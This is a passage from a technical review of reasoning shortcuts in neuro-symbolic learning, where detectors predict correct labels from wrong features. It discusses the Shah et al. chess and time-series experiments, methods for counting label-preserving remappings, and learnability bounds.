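| Detector | Predictive accuracy | Explanatory fidelity | Correct labels that rest on wrong features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented | 100 (0.00) | 100 (0.00) | 0 |
| Unsegmented, pre-trained, α = 0.1 | 82.07 (6.59) | 76.05 (10.23) | 7.3 |
| Unsegmented, pre-trained, α = 0.2 | 81.48 (4.44) | 76.08 (7.78) | 6.6 |
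| Unsegmented, pre-trained, α = 0.3 | 81.56 (4.61) | 75.37 (10.28) | 7.6 |
| Unsegmented, pre-trained, α = 0.4 | 76.80 (7.73) | 67.70 (12.57) | 11.8 |
| Unsegmented, pre-trained, α = 0.5 | 69.12 (7.24) | 52.09 (11.44) | 24.6 |
| Unsegmented, pre-trained, α = 0.6 | 62.71 (2.77) | 29.88 (3.04) | 52.4 |
| Unsegmented, uninformed | 75.79 (11.86) | 36.81 (16.85) | 51.4 |

About half of the uninformed model's correct labels rest on the wrong shapes. This is a serious failure, but the result is much better than in chess. A class has five to eight conjuncts, so a detector that found the right class and then picked one of its conjuncts at random would get the shapes right between 13 and 20 percent of the time. The model's detector gets them right 49 percent of the time. It therefore learned a good deal about the shapes from labels alone, but not reliably, because some runs did far better than others,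 with a standard deviation of 17 points.

Pre-training at corruption rates from 0.1 to 0.3 roughly doubled fidelity, and the exact rate within that range made little difference. The fidelity gain of 39 points is much larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy rose by only about six points, which is too small a gain to be sure of with five runs and such large standard deviations.

Heavier corruption eventually removes the benefit. At a rate of 0.5, the model was nearly 7 points less accurate than the uninformed one, but its fidelity was 15 points higher. At 0.6, it was worse on both measures. At two-thirds, the corrupted labels would carry no information, because each of the three shapes in a set would be equally common among them.

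Training with the semantic loss further improved the pre-trained detectors. Shah and colleagues compared each detector before and after this second stage, and the relative improvement in accuracy and fidelity peaked at 28 to 33 percent, for corruption rates between 0.4 and 0.5. Labels can thus improve a detector that is already roughly right, even though in chess, training on them from random weights did not produce a good one.

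Shah and colleagues advise "Pre-process. Otherwise pre-train", where pre-processing means segmentation. Both tables support that order of preference, provided the pre-training labels are not too corrupt. Pre-training on imperfect labels is one of several ways to inform a detector.

### Weaknesses in the design

The biggest omission from the published results is a majority-class baseline, the accuracy of a model that always predicts the most common label. We can estimate it from the chess rules. In Tsamoura and Michael's theory, the rule for attacks compares only the attacker's square with the target square, so pieces appear to attack through one another. If pieces otherwise move as in ordinary chess, about 87 percent of the 6,160 legal boards are safe. If the test boards were an even sample of legal boards, a program that always answered "safe" would have beaten every unsegmented model in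 the chess table.

The original data may have a different mix of labels, and an equal split would put the baseline at 33 percent. But if about 80 percent of the test boards were safe, the uninformed model could reach its 79.9 percent by answering "safe" every time. Its detector might output much the same safe position for every image. Its fidelity would still be low, but it would be a poor example of accurate prediction from wrong features, because it would have learned little beyond the most common answer. The model's collapse score, or its accuracy on each label, would show whether this happened.

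This objection is much weaker for the time series. Each of the four classes has five to eight conjuncts, so the largest class can hold at most 8 of 23, or 35 percent. If conjuncts are about equally frequent, an accuracy of 76 percent is far above the baseline. The time series are therefore better evidence than the chess boards that a model can learn to predict labels while misidentifying the features, though the chess result is more dramatic.

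The conditions also differ in more than segmentation. The published architectures imply about 44,000 adjustable weights for the segmented chess network and about 677,000 for the unsegmented one. The learning rate for the semantic loss was 0.001 with segmentation and 0.00001 without it. The lower rate suits a detector that needs only small corrections after pre-training. If Shah and colleagues also used it for the uninformed detector, with the same 15 passes through the data, insufficient training could explain part of that detector's failure. The pre-trained detectors had 40 additional passes during pre-training.

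In the time series, the segmented inputs were 150 steps long, and each began exactly where a shape began. The unsegmented inputs were 256 steps long, with extra material and uncertain starting points, and the network also had to find the boundaries between shapes. However, it had only three options per feature, whereas the segmented network had to choose among all nine shapes.

The lowest corruption rate in either table is 0.1, so it is unclear how much of the drop in chess fidelity from 95 to 63 percent comes from the corrupted labels and how much from the harder task of reading a whole board. A detector pre-trained on clean labels would have helped to separate these effects. If that detector also fell well short of 95 percent, the network or its training would account for part of the drop.

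Random corruption is also an easy test of imperfect prior knowledge. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, but a detector transferred from different equipment is likely to repeat the same mistake. For example, a heart-signal detector trained at one hospital might misread a particular waveform every time it appears in another hospital's recordings. If the theory still yields the right diagnosis, the semantic loss does not penalize the mistake. The good results at a corruption rate of 0.3 therefore do not show that a transferred detector with a 30 percent error rate would do as well.

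Both domains are simulated, and the time-series test set consists of reordered series, so it does not test the detector on signals from a new source. The domains also differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why the gap was larger in chess. Shah and colleagues conjecture that complex theories need some pre-training to reach reasonable fidelity, but the chess theory differs from the others in its input, its network and probably its mix of labels, as well as its size.

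## Checking before training whether labels can determine the features

Shah and colleagues found the false explanations in their chess model only after training it, and only because they knew which piece stood on every square. A builder can check before training whether such a failure is possible, because that depends on the theory, the training data, the training objective and the design of the detector, all of which the builder already knows, at least roughly.

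### Two combinations with one label

Let β(c) be the label that the theory infers from the feature combination c. Suppose two different combinations, c and c′, have the same label, and let f* be a perfect detector. Now build another detector, f, that outputs c′ wherever f* outputs c, outputs c wherever f* outputs c′, and agrees with f* everywhere else. Because β(c) = β(c′),

$$\beta(f(x))=\beta(f^*(x))\quad\text{for every input }x$$

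The two detectors have the same loss on every labelled example that anyone could collect, so even unlimited data cannot steer training towards the correct one. In statistical terms, the labels do not *identify* the features. Marconato and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers detectors with uncertain outputs.

For a network flexible enough to represent f, which the proof requires, labels determine the features only if each label in the data follows from exactly one combination of feature values. A theory that computes 2a + b from two bits meets this condition, because each label (0, 1, 2 or 3) comes from only one combination. The theory "a or b" fails because three combinations make it true. Few practical theories meet the condition. For example, the BDD-OIA driving task has 21 yes-or-no features but only four yes-or-no actions, so at most 16 combinations of actions have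 to cover a far larger number of scenes.

A less flexible network may be unable to make the exchange, as with the segmented chess detector. Checking this requires a way to list the exchanges a particular detector can make.

### Counting remappings

A *remapping* is a function from true feature combinations to detected ones. For example, the detector that exchanges pedestrians and red lights has a remapping that sends "pedestrian only" to "red light only" and vice versa, and leaves the other two combinations alone. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed that counting shortcuts amounts to counting the remappings that preserve every training label:

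$$\text{number of shortcuts}=\sum_{r\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbf{1}\big[\beta(r(c))=\beta(c)\ \text{for every }c\in S\big]-1$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of remappings that the detector can learn, and S is the set of true feature combinations in the training data. The final 1 removes the identity remapping, which corresponds to a correct detector and always passes the test.

The formula assumes that each input determines its true features and that the theory gives each combination of features a single label. The first assumption fails if, for example, a pedestrian is hidden behind a van. The formula also covers only *deterministic* shortcuts, in which the detector always gives the same definite output for the same true features.

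If all four combinations in the two-feature driving rule occur in training and the detector is fully flexible, there are 27 label-preserving remappings. The single "go" combination must map to itself, and each of the three "stop" combinations can map to any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. One of these remappings leaves every combination unchanged, and the other 26 are shortcuts. The number is the same for all four families of models described earlier.

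### Exclusive-or on two bits

Marconato and colleagues use exclusive-or, where the label is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, to show how much the detector's design matters.

| True bits | Label | Detected bits that preserve the label |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 00 or 11 |
| 11 | 0 | 00 or 11 |
| 01 | 1 | 01 or 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 01 or 10 |

A detector that reads both bits together can map each of the four combinations to any of the four, independently of the others. Of the 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings, 2⁴ = 16 preserve every label. One of these is correct and the other 15 are shortcuts, even though the training data contain every case. A collapse score could reveal the 12 shortcuts that merge combinations, but not the three that only rename them.

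Now suppose the detector processes each bit separately. It can then do only four things to a bit: copy it, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. A constant output would ignore a bit that affects the label, and flipping only one bit would reverse every label. That leaves copying both bits, which is correct, and flipping both, which is the only remaining shortcut.

### Two sums, then four

The digit-addition task from the first section had two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Suppose one classifier reads each digit image separately. A remapping r then assigns a value from 0 to 9 to each of the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5, subject to two equations:

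$$r(4)+r(5)=9,\qquad r(3)+r(2)=5$$

r(4) can take any of ten values, each of which determines r(5), and r(3) can take any value from 0 to 5, each of which determines r(2). There are therefore 10 × 6 = 60 label-preserving remappings, of which 59 are shortcuts. More images of the same two sums would not remove any of these shortcuts, but Marconato and colleagues show that adding two new sums is enough to remove them.

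| Training sums | Label-preserving remappings | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 60 | 59 |
| These two and 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 | 5 |
| These two and 5 + 3 = 8 | 6 | 5 |
| All four | 1 | 0 |

The sum 5 + 5 = 10 forces r(5) to be 5, and 4 + 5 = 9 then forces r(4) to be 4. With r(5) settled, 5 + 3 = 8 gives r(3) = 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 gives r(2) = 2. Either new sum alone would leave five shortcuts.

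The result holds only for the four digits that occur in training. The classifier can't learn to read a 6 from these sums. The result also depends on the classifier reading each digit separately, which rules out swapping the two digits in a sum.

### When a count of zero guarantees correct features

Detectors output probabilities, so a detector might conceivably avoid every deterministic shortcut and still be wrong by hedging between combinations. A theorem from 2025, which Marconato and colleagues restate, rules this out. If the number of deterministic shortcuts is zero, every detector that achieves the best possible label loss identifies the features correctly on the data distribution. The theorem has four assumptions:

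- The labels depend on the input only through the features, and the theory describes that dependence correctly.
- Each input has one true feature combination.
- Each feature combination has one label.
- The model satisfies *extremality*, which means that hedging between combinations with different labels never pays. The most probable label must end up with a lower probability than it could get if the detector committed to one combination.

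An addition model illustrates extremality. If a detector is evenly split between "0, 1" and "0, 2", the sums 1 and 2 each get a probability of 0.5, whereas a definite reading would give one of them a probability of 1. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss satisfy extremality, as do Logic Tensor Networks for suitable choices of the fuzzy "and" and "or".

When a flexible probabilistic model reaches the best possible loss, it gives the correct label a probability of 1, so every combination to which the detector gives any probability must yield that label. If one of those combinations were wrong, a detector that always output it in the same circumstances would also get every label right. That detector would be a deterministic shortcut, and there are none, so all of those combinations must be correct.

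Conversely, a single deterministic shortcut creates infinitely many uncertain ones, because any mixture of it with the correct detector also fits the labels. Some models, however, cannot represent every mixture. Marconato and colleagues found that if a combination can have several labels, there may be uncertain solutions that are not mixtures of deterministic ones. In that case, a count of zero deterministic shortcuts guarantees much less.

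The theorem assumes that the detector reaches the exact optimum and that the whole data distribution is available. Real training falls short of this, so estimating how far off the features may be requires finite-sample bounds, which depend on the theory and the detector.

### Four factors

Each part of the counting formula corresponds to something a builder can change. The table applies one change of each kind to the examples above.

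| Factor | Part of the formula | Example of a change | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | β | Replace "a or b" with 2a + b | 26 | 0 |
| Data coverage | S | Add 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the two sums | 59 | 0 |
| Objective | The condition in brackets | Also require different digits to get different values | 59 | 35 |
| Detector architecture | 𝒜 | Process the two bits of exclusive-or separately | 15 | 1 |

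The change of objective represents a *reconstruction loss*, which penalises a model that cannot redraw the input from its detected features. A detector that reads both 2 and 5 as 4 can satisfy the two sums, but it cannot redraw both digits from the same value. The loss does not penalise a detector that misreads the four digits as four different values.

These changes differ greatly in the effort they require, and some are impossible in practice. For example, an engineer cannot replace "stop for a pedestrian or a red light" with a rule that has a separate label for each case, because traffic law sets the rule.

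### Counting with countrss

Even with three yes-or-no features, a flexible detector has 8⁸ possible remappings, or about 16.8 million, which is too many to check by hand. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore wrote *countrss*, a program that counts shortcuts without training a model.

The program represents a remapping as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each true feature value and a column for each detected value. In the driving example, a 1 in the row "red light" and the column "pedestrian" means that the detector outputs "pedestrian" when there is a red light. The program then writes a logical formula about the entries that is true exactly when every training label stays correct. Each solution of the formula is one label-preserving remapping, so existing software for *model counting*, which counts the solutions of logical formulas, can count these remappings. For large tasks, countrss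 uses an approximate counter whose estimate falls within a chosen margin of error with high probability.

Bortolotti and colleagues tried this check on two rules for three bits. AND is true if all three bits are 1, and XOR is true if an odd number of them are 1.

| Rule | All eight combinations in training | One training example |
|---|---|---|
| And | 6 | 48 if its label is true, 336 if false |
| Exclusive-or | 24 | 192 |

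These totals are described as shortcuts, but each includes the correct remapping, so "and" has five shortcuts with full data and exclusive-or has 23. Users of such a tool need to know whether it gives a shortcut-free task a score of 0 or 1.

The totals are consistent with a search through 384 candidates. There are six ways to pair the three detected bits with the true ones, and each bit can then be copied, flipped or replaced by a constant 0 or 1, which gives 6 × 4³ = 384. With full data, "and" permits only the six pairings. Exclusive-or also permits flipping any two bits, so each pairing has four permitted versions, or 24 in total.

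This search is much narrower than a search over flexible detectors, which have 65,535 shortcuts for three-bit exclusive-or. Marconato and colleagues note that the method assumes each detected feature depends on a single true feature, so it cannot represent the driving shortcut that outputs "red light" when either a red light or a pedestrian is present. If the detector processes the whole image at once, the count is only a minimum, and a count of zero does not show that the task is free of shortcuts.

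### Searching for a second solution

A builder who only needs to know whether shortcuts exist can stop searching after finding one. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He and Li, 2025) turns the question into a *constraint satisfaction problem*, which means finding values for several variables under fixed restrictions. The paper assumes that the detector sorts the raw inputs into groups and gives every member of a group the same feature value. Each group is a variable, the feature values are its options, and each training example is a restriction. In the addition task, the variables are "images of 2", "images of 3" and so on, and the example 4 + 5 = 9 restricts the values of "images of 4" and "images of 5".

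Their criterion is that the task is learnable if and only if the puzzle has exactly one solution. If it has several, the feature error that can remain with unlimited data depends on how much the solutions disagree. For example, adding the sum 5 + 5 = 10 to the two original sums leaves six solutions, which all agree on 4 and 5 but not on 2 and 3. A builder then knows that the labels determine 4 and 5, and that 2 and 3 still need attention.

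Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use a similar puzzle in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* but focus on one-to-one mappings, in which every detector output has a different meaning. They considered a simple test that could replace the search, *discrimination*, which requires that swapping two values in a valid mapping never produce another valid mapping.

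A task that fails this test has a shortcut, because the swap creates a second valid mapping and a shortcut-free task has only one. Suppose four outputs should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the theory requires the outer two and the inner two to each add up to 3. Swapping 1 and 2 gives 0, 2, 1 and 3, which also fits. In all, eight one-to-one mappings fit, and the seven unintended ones are shortcuts.

A task can pass the test and still have more than one solution. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the theory requires each output to be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks the rule, so the task passes. But the mappings 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 are also valid, because they shift all three values by the same amount. Takemura and colleagues leave open which simple conditions would guarantee a single solution.

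They also proved that deciding whether a task is shortcut-free is *coNP-complete*. A proposed shortcut is quick to verify, but there is probably no equally quick way to verify on every task that none exists. Counting the shortcuts is *#P-complete*, as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Finding the smallest set of extra constraints from a given list that removes all the shortcuts is NP-hard.

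These results concern the worst case. Takemura and colleagues analyzed eight benchmark tasks with a solver for answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to listing solutions. Each analysis took less than 0.6 seconds, but the solver stopped after 10,000 mappings.

| Task | Detector outputs | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
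| Four sums of the digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Systems of digit equations | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Coloured shapes (Kandinsky), reduced | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| Rendered objects (CLE4EVR) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Driving photographs (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| Rendered driving scenes (SDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

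The "any mapping" column is the safer guide, because ordinary training does not force a network to give every output a different meaning. In the second task, for example, the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The one-to-one analysis finds no shortcuts, but a detector can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 and still get every sum right.

The figures for the last four tasks are rougher because Takemura and colleagues used between two and eight invented examples for each instead of the real training sets. More examples can only remove shortcuts, so the full datasets may permit fewer. A more basic objection, from Xu (2026) in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, is that the one-to-one analysis treats all outputs as sharing one list of values. The outputs for the rendered objects are colours, shapes, materials and sizes, which have lists of different lengths, so a one-to-one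 match between eight such outputs and a common list has no natural meaning.

Takemura and colleagues also tested a repair procedure. It finds a shortcut, picks an output on which the shortcut is wrong, fixes that output to its correct meaning and repeats the search. This removed every shortcut in six of the eight tasks. Fixing one or two outputs was enough for the digit tasks, but BDD-OIA needed all 21, which means the builder had to specify every feature by hand without any help from the labels.

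The procedure did not succeed on CLE4EVR or SDD-OIA within its limit of 100 steps. This is hard to explain, since each step should fix a new output and the tasks have only 8 and 21 outputs, respectively.

### Which solution training will reach

The optimiser, the starting weights and the appearance of the images all influence whether training finds the right digits, so the 59 shortcuts in the two-sum task do not imply a 1 in 60 chance of success.

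On some tasks, models that fit the labels have nearly always learned a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, semantic-loss models and Logic Tensor Networks on all eight combinations of three-bit exclusive-or, with the true bits as input, so there was nothing difficult to recognise. For each method they collected 30 runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly, and all 90 had learned a shortcut. On the addition of two handwritten digits, with every pair of digits in the training data, the share of runs that learned a shortcut was 97 percent for DeepProbLog, 83 percent for the semantic loss and 100 percent for Logic Tensor Networks.

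When the models had to process each feature separately, no run on either task learned a shortcut. The theory predicts this for addition. For three-bit exclusive-or, it predicts this only if all three bits share a single function, because a shared function that flips one bit flips all three, which changes every label. Three separate functions could still flip two of the bits and leave every label unchanged.

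In other cases, models don't learn most of the shortcuts available to them. Xu trained models on arithmetic with handwritten digits and found 94 correct answers derived from misread digits among 40,000 predictions. In all 94, the answer was a product of 0, which stays the same if one digit is 0 and the other is misread. Twelve other answers also allowed misreadings that the detector could have learned, but none occurred. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all the errors shifted to problems containing 7.

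Xu's 94 cases are individual misreadings, whereas the exclusive-or experiment produced systematic reassignments, so the two failure rates are not comparable. But Xu's cases show why a count alone cannot be used to rank tasks by danger. Xu also estimated that independent misreadings at the models' usual rates would produce 6.2 such cases per training run, and the actual figure was 9.4. The structure of multiplication explains where the errors occurred, but training made them about 50% more common than independent misreadings would.

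According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), a model that treats the features as independent becomes confident in one of the feature combinations that fit the labels equally well, although it has no evidence favoring that one. A detector's confidence in "red light" therefore does not show that training reached the right solution. If the count is above zero, the builder has to change one of the four factors or check the trained detector against known features.

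## Estimating how the gap grows with the size of the theory

Counting shortcuts can show that a theory permits false explanations, but not how many a trained model will give. Shah and colleagues suggested that the danger grows with the complexity of the theory. Their chess theory is more complex than their time-series theories because each conjunct fixes nine features instead of three and each label has many more conjuncts. These two differences affect the gap through separate mechanisms, and some theories can grow very large without widening it.

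### Longer conjuncts

Fidelity requires every feature to be right, so if a detector gets each of n features right with probability a and its errors are independent, its expected fidelity is aⁿ. For a = 0.95, expected fidelity is 86 percent with three features, 63 percent with nine and 34 percent with the 21 features of BDD-OIA. To reach 95 percent with nine features, the detector must get each one right 99.4 percent of the time.

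The scores of the pre-trained chess detectors roughly fit this formula. Taking the ninth root of a chess fidelity, or the cube root of a time-series fidelity, gives the accuracy per feature that would produce it under the formula, which puts the two domains on the same scale. All values are percentages.

| Detector | Chess fidelity | Chess, per feature | Time-series fidelity | Time series, per feature |
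|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented | 94.7 | 99.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Pre-trained, α = 0.1 | 62.7 | 94.9 | 76.1 | 91.3 |
| Pre-trained, α = 0.2 | 48.1 | 92.2 | 76.1 | 91.3 |
| Pre-trained, α = 0.3 | 43.3 | 91.1 | 75.4 | 91.0 |
| Uninformed | 0.1 | 46.4 | 36.8 | 71.7 |

Feature by feature, the pre-trained chess detectors are at least as good as the time-series ones, so their lower fidelity comes from the exact-match measure. The uninformed chess detectors, however, remain far behind their time-series counterparts after the correction. The 46.4 percent figure is rough because it rests on about two correct boards in 2,000 and assumes that errors on different squares are independent, which is unlikely.

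Conjunct length also limits the gap, because P − E cannot exceed 1 − E. If each feature is 95 percent accurate, the limit is 14 percentage points for three features and 37 for nine. How close a model comes to the limit depends on the share of wrong explanations that still give the right label, (P − E)/(1 − E). Calculated from Shah and colleagues' averages, this share is 59 to 63 percent for the pre-trained chess detectors and 23 to 25 percent for the time-series ones.

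The number of conjuncts per label can explain most of that difference. If about 87 percent of legal boards are safe, as estimated earlier, a misread safe board will usually be mistaken for another safe board and still get the right label. For the time series, Shah and colleagues sample from a range that excludes its upper limit of eight, so each label has five to seven of the 27 combinations. A wrong combination picked at random has the right label only 15 to 23 percent of the time.

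### More conjuncts per label

The 27 remappings of the driving rule follow a general pattern. If a label has M conjuncts, all of which occur in training, and nothing restricts the detector, the label multiplies the number of label-preserving remappings by M^M. Two conjuncts give a factor of 4, three give 27 and five give 3,125. If the 27 time-series combinations are divided among the four classes as evenly as possible, there are about 2.6 × 10²² such remappings. For chess, the factor for "safe" alone has roughly 20,000 digits.

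Fidelity falls much more slowly than these numbers suggest. A given conjunct maps to itself in one out of every M label-preserving remappings, so a random remapping gets one conjunct per label right on average, whatever the value of M. If all combinations are equally common, its expected fidelity is the number of labels divided by the number of combinations, which is 4/27 (15 percent) for the time series and 3/6,160 (0.05 percent) for chess. The uninformed time-series detector reached 37 percent, clearly better than a random remapping. The uninformed chess detector reached 0.10 percent, which is not clearly better, because it got two boards right out of 2,000 and one would be expected by chance.

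A shared classifier can remove the effect. The sum 9 has ten explanations as a sum of two digits, and the sum 9,999 has 10,000 explanations as a sum of two numbers with up to four digits. If a single classifier reads every digit and the training data cover all the digits well, only the correct reading of the digits fits the labels in either task. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* tested addition and multiplication with numbers of one to four digits. At every length, models that learned to predict the labels also learned to read the digits.

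The same paper also replaced the sum of two digits with its remainder after division by a fixed number. Changing the divisor varies the ambiguity while the images and the detector stay the same. The table covers five divisors. It assumes that all 100 pairs of digits occur and that different digits get different readings.

| Divisor | Explanations per label | Readings that preserve every label | Digits on which those readings disagree |
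|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 or 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 12 to 14 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 32 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 28,800 | 10 |

Divisors 9 and 10 each permit exactly one shortcut. The shortcut for 9 swaps only 0 and 9, while the one for 10 moves every digit by five, so that 0 becomes 5, 1 becomes 6 and so on. He and Li proved that the average feature error with unlimited data is at most the share of digits on which the valid readings disagree, which is 20 percent for 9 and 100 percent for 10. Counting shortcuts or explanations per label would not have shown this difference.

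### Knowledge complexity

*Knowledge complexity*, which Yang and colleagues introduced, runs in the opposite direction, because a higher value leaves less ambiguity. It is the average number of feature combinations that the theory rules out for an observed label:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,\text{number of combinations } c \text{ with } \beta(c)\neq y\,\big]$$

In the two-feature driving rule, "go" rules out three combinations and "stop" rules out one. If all four combinations are equally common, D is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. With exclusive-or, each label rules out two combinations, so D is 2. With the theory 2a + b, each label leaves only one possible combination, so D is 3, the maximum for four combinations.

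The value depends on the data as well as the rules. Yang and colleagues compare a training set that contains only 0 + 0 = 0 with one that contains only 0 + 1 = 1. The first example rules out 99 of the 100 digit pairs and determines how the detector must read 0. The second rules out 98 and lets the detector swap 0 and 1.

A high D does not by itself keep shortcut risk low. If D is less than C − 1, where C is the total number of combinations, and nothing restricts the network, shortcut risk can grow without limit while the label loss is zero, as noted earlier. The detector can put nearly all its probability on a wrong combination that fits the label, and as the probability of the true combination approaches zero, its negative logarithm grows without limit. This can happen even if a theory with a million combinations rules out all but two for every label.

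Yang and colleagues obtained a finite bound by restricting the network. One version limits how unequal its probabilities can be, and the other assumes that pre-training has already made every wrong combination improbable. In both cases, the expected shortcut risk satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\le\tfrac12\ln(C-D)+\gamma$$

where γ depends on the restriction and on C. The difference C − D is the average number of combinations that a label leaves possible. If it rises from 2 to 200, the first term of the bound rises by 2.3.

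D is less useful for comparing theories with different numbers of features. Adding a yes-or-no feature that the driving rule ignores would double D from 1.5 to 3, although the labels would provide no more information about the scene. D is about 134 million for the chess theory and about 20 for the time-series theories, which makes chess look far safer. C − D gives a more sensible comparison, with about 4,700 combinations left per label in chess and about 7 in the time series.

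Even C − D can rank theories wrongly when one detector reads every input. In the remainder task, an average of 10 digit pairs are consistent with a label for divisor 10, and 11.1 for divisor 9. Divisor 10 therefore looks better by knowledge complexity, even though it is the one whose shortcut gets every digit wrong.

### Bounds for a shared detector

Stronger guarantees are possible if one detector reads k inputs drawn independently from the same source. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, proved a bound on the *feature risk* (the probability of misreading an input) in terms of the *label risk* (the probability of predicting a wrong label).

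Their condition, a form of *unambiguity*, requires that when all k inputs have the same value, changing them all to another shared value changes the label. Sums and products of digits meet this condition. Exclusive-or fails because (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same label, and the remainder task with divisor 10 fails because 0 + 0 and 5 + 5 both leave 0. A guarantee that covers every possible data source needs this condition, since a source might supply only copies of one image.

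To derive the bound, let e_ij be the probability that an input has value i and the detector reads it as j. All k inputs suffer this same mistake with probability e_ij^k, and the condition ensures that the label is then wrong. The label risk is therefore at least the sum of e_ij^k over all possible mistakes. With v possible values there are v(v − 1) mistakes, and the sum is smallest when the feature risk is spread evenly among them. This gives

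$$R_{\text{feature}}\le\big[v(v-1)\big]^{(k-1)/k}\,R_{\text{label}}^{\,1/k}$$

The next table applies the bound to a label risk of 1 percent. Its last column gives v^(2k−2)/ε^k, the main factor in the number of training examples the theorem requires, for ten values and a target feature risk ε of 10 percent.

| Inputs k | Feature risk allowed, ignoring the constant | With the constant, two values | With the constant, ten values | Main factor in the sample bound |
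|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 14% | 95% | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 22% | 34% | no guarantee | 10⁷ |
| 9 | 60% | no guarantee | no guarantee | 10²⁵ |

The figures in the second column are attainable. Suppose an alarm should sound only if all nine sensors in a room detect heat, and every room in the data is cold. If a detector misreads each cold sensor as hot with probability 0.6, independently of the others, it raises a false alarm only when it misreads all nine. This happens with probability 0.6⁹, or about 1 percent. With two sensors, a 10 percent feature risk produces the same label risk.

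The bound is much better for sums, because misreading a single digit always changes the total. Wang and colleagues proved that if there is an input that always changes the label when it alone changes, the feature risk is at most roughly proportional to the label risk, whatever the number of inputs. The required number of examples then grows in proportion to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/ε^k. Products lack this property because, when one digit is 0, the detector can misread another without changing the result. The faster rate applies only when the errors are already small. For two inputs with ten possible values each, the proof requires a target feature risk of at most 1 in 1,600.

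Between these extremes, the exponent depends on how many inputs the detector must misread together before the label is certain to change. That number is one for a sum of nine inputs and nine for the nine-sensor alarm. It is a better guide to how the gap grows than the length of the conjuncts.

The bounds do not cover every model with a shared detector. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* objects that the condition requires the theory to accept k identical values, and many theories do not. For example, no legal chess board has the same piece on all nine squares. The contents of the squares also depend on one another, so the 60 percent figure does not apply to the segmented chess model. The bounds also do not apply to the two-sum addition task from the previous section, where 4 always appears with 5, so the inputs are not independent.

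### Feature values that are harder to learn

An average over all features can hide large differences between individual values. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2024), in *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning*, studied a task in which the label is the larger of two handwritten digits. When all digits were equally common, 0 was the hardest to learn. The rule alone produced this imbalance, which usually comes from some values being rare in the data.

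If the detector reads a 0 as a 1, the label changes only when the other digit is also 0. If it reads a 9 as an 8, the label changes unless the other digit is a correctly read 9. The table compares the effects of misreading one value 10 percent of the time when the detector makes no other mistakes.

| Data | Labels wrong if 10% of zeros become 1 | Labels wrong if 10% of nines become 8 |
|---|---|---|
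| All digits equally common | 0.19% | 1.8% |
| All labels equally common | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The second row reverses the order. Every label from 0 to 9 is equally common only if about 32 percent of the digits are zeros and only 5 percent are nines. Pairs of zeros then make up a tenth of the data instead of a hundredth, and by the bounds Wang and colleagues calculated, 0 is the easiest digit to learn.

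They obtained these bounds by searching for the largest possible error on one value, given the label risk, the theory and the frequency of each value. The frequencies can be estimated from the labels, so a builder can find the vulnerable values without annotating any features. Evaluators should also report accuracy for each value, because a detector that read every 0 as a 1 would still be 90 percent accurate on digits and 99 percent accurate on labels if all digits were equally common.

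### Evidence from experiments

No published experiment appears to vary a theory's size while holding everything else fixed, or to test systematically whether the number of shortcuts predicts feature accuracy. Existing experiments each cover part of the question.

Wang and colleagues (2023) varied the number of handwritten digits in a weighted sum. Digit accuracy stayed above 98 percent even with ten digits when the weights were known. When NeuroLog also had to learn the weights, its digit accuracy fell from 97 percent with two digits to 61 percent with three, with 4,000 training examples in each case. Longer sums did little harm until the model had to learn the weights, which fits the theory. Four digits required too much computation for NeuroLog unless it considered only the most probable explanations, and that approximation lowered accuracy in the smaller tasks.

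Yang and colleagues found experimentally that shortcut risk fell as knowledge complexity rose, for abductive learning and for other neuro-symbolic methods. This agrees with the direction of their bound, but shortcut risk depends on the detector's confidence, so the result does not show how quickly fidelity changes.

The remainder experiments in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* come closest to a direct test. He and Li compared feature accuracy with the limit set by disagreement, using four image datasets and five runs per setting. Where the valid readings disagreed on many digits, feature accuracy stayed low even with more training data. But a smaller divisor also means fewer possible labels, so each label carries less information. All the detectors also started from pre-trained weights. The results are therefore little evidence of how an untrained network would perform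 when reading a whole chess board at once.

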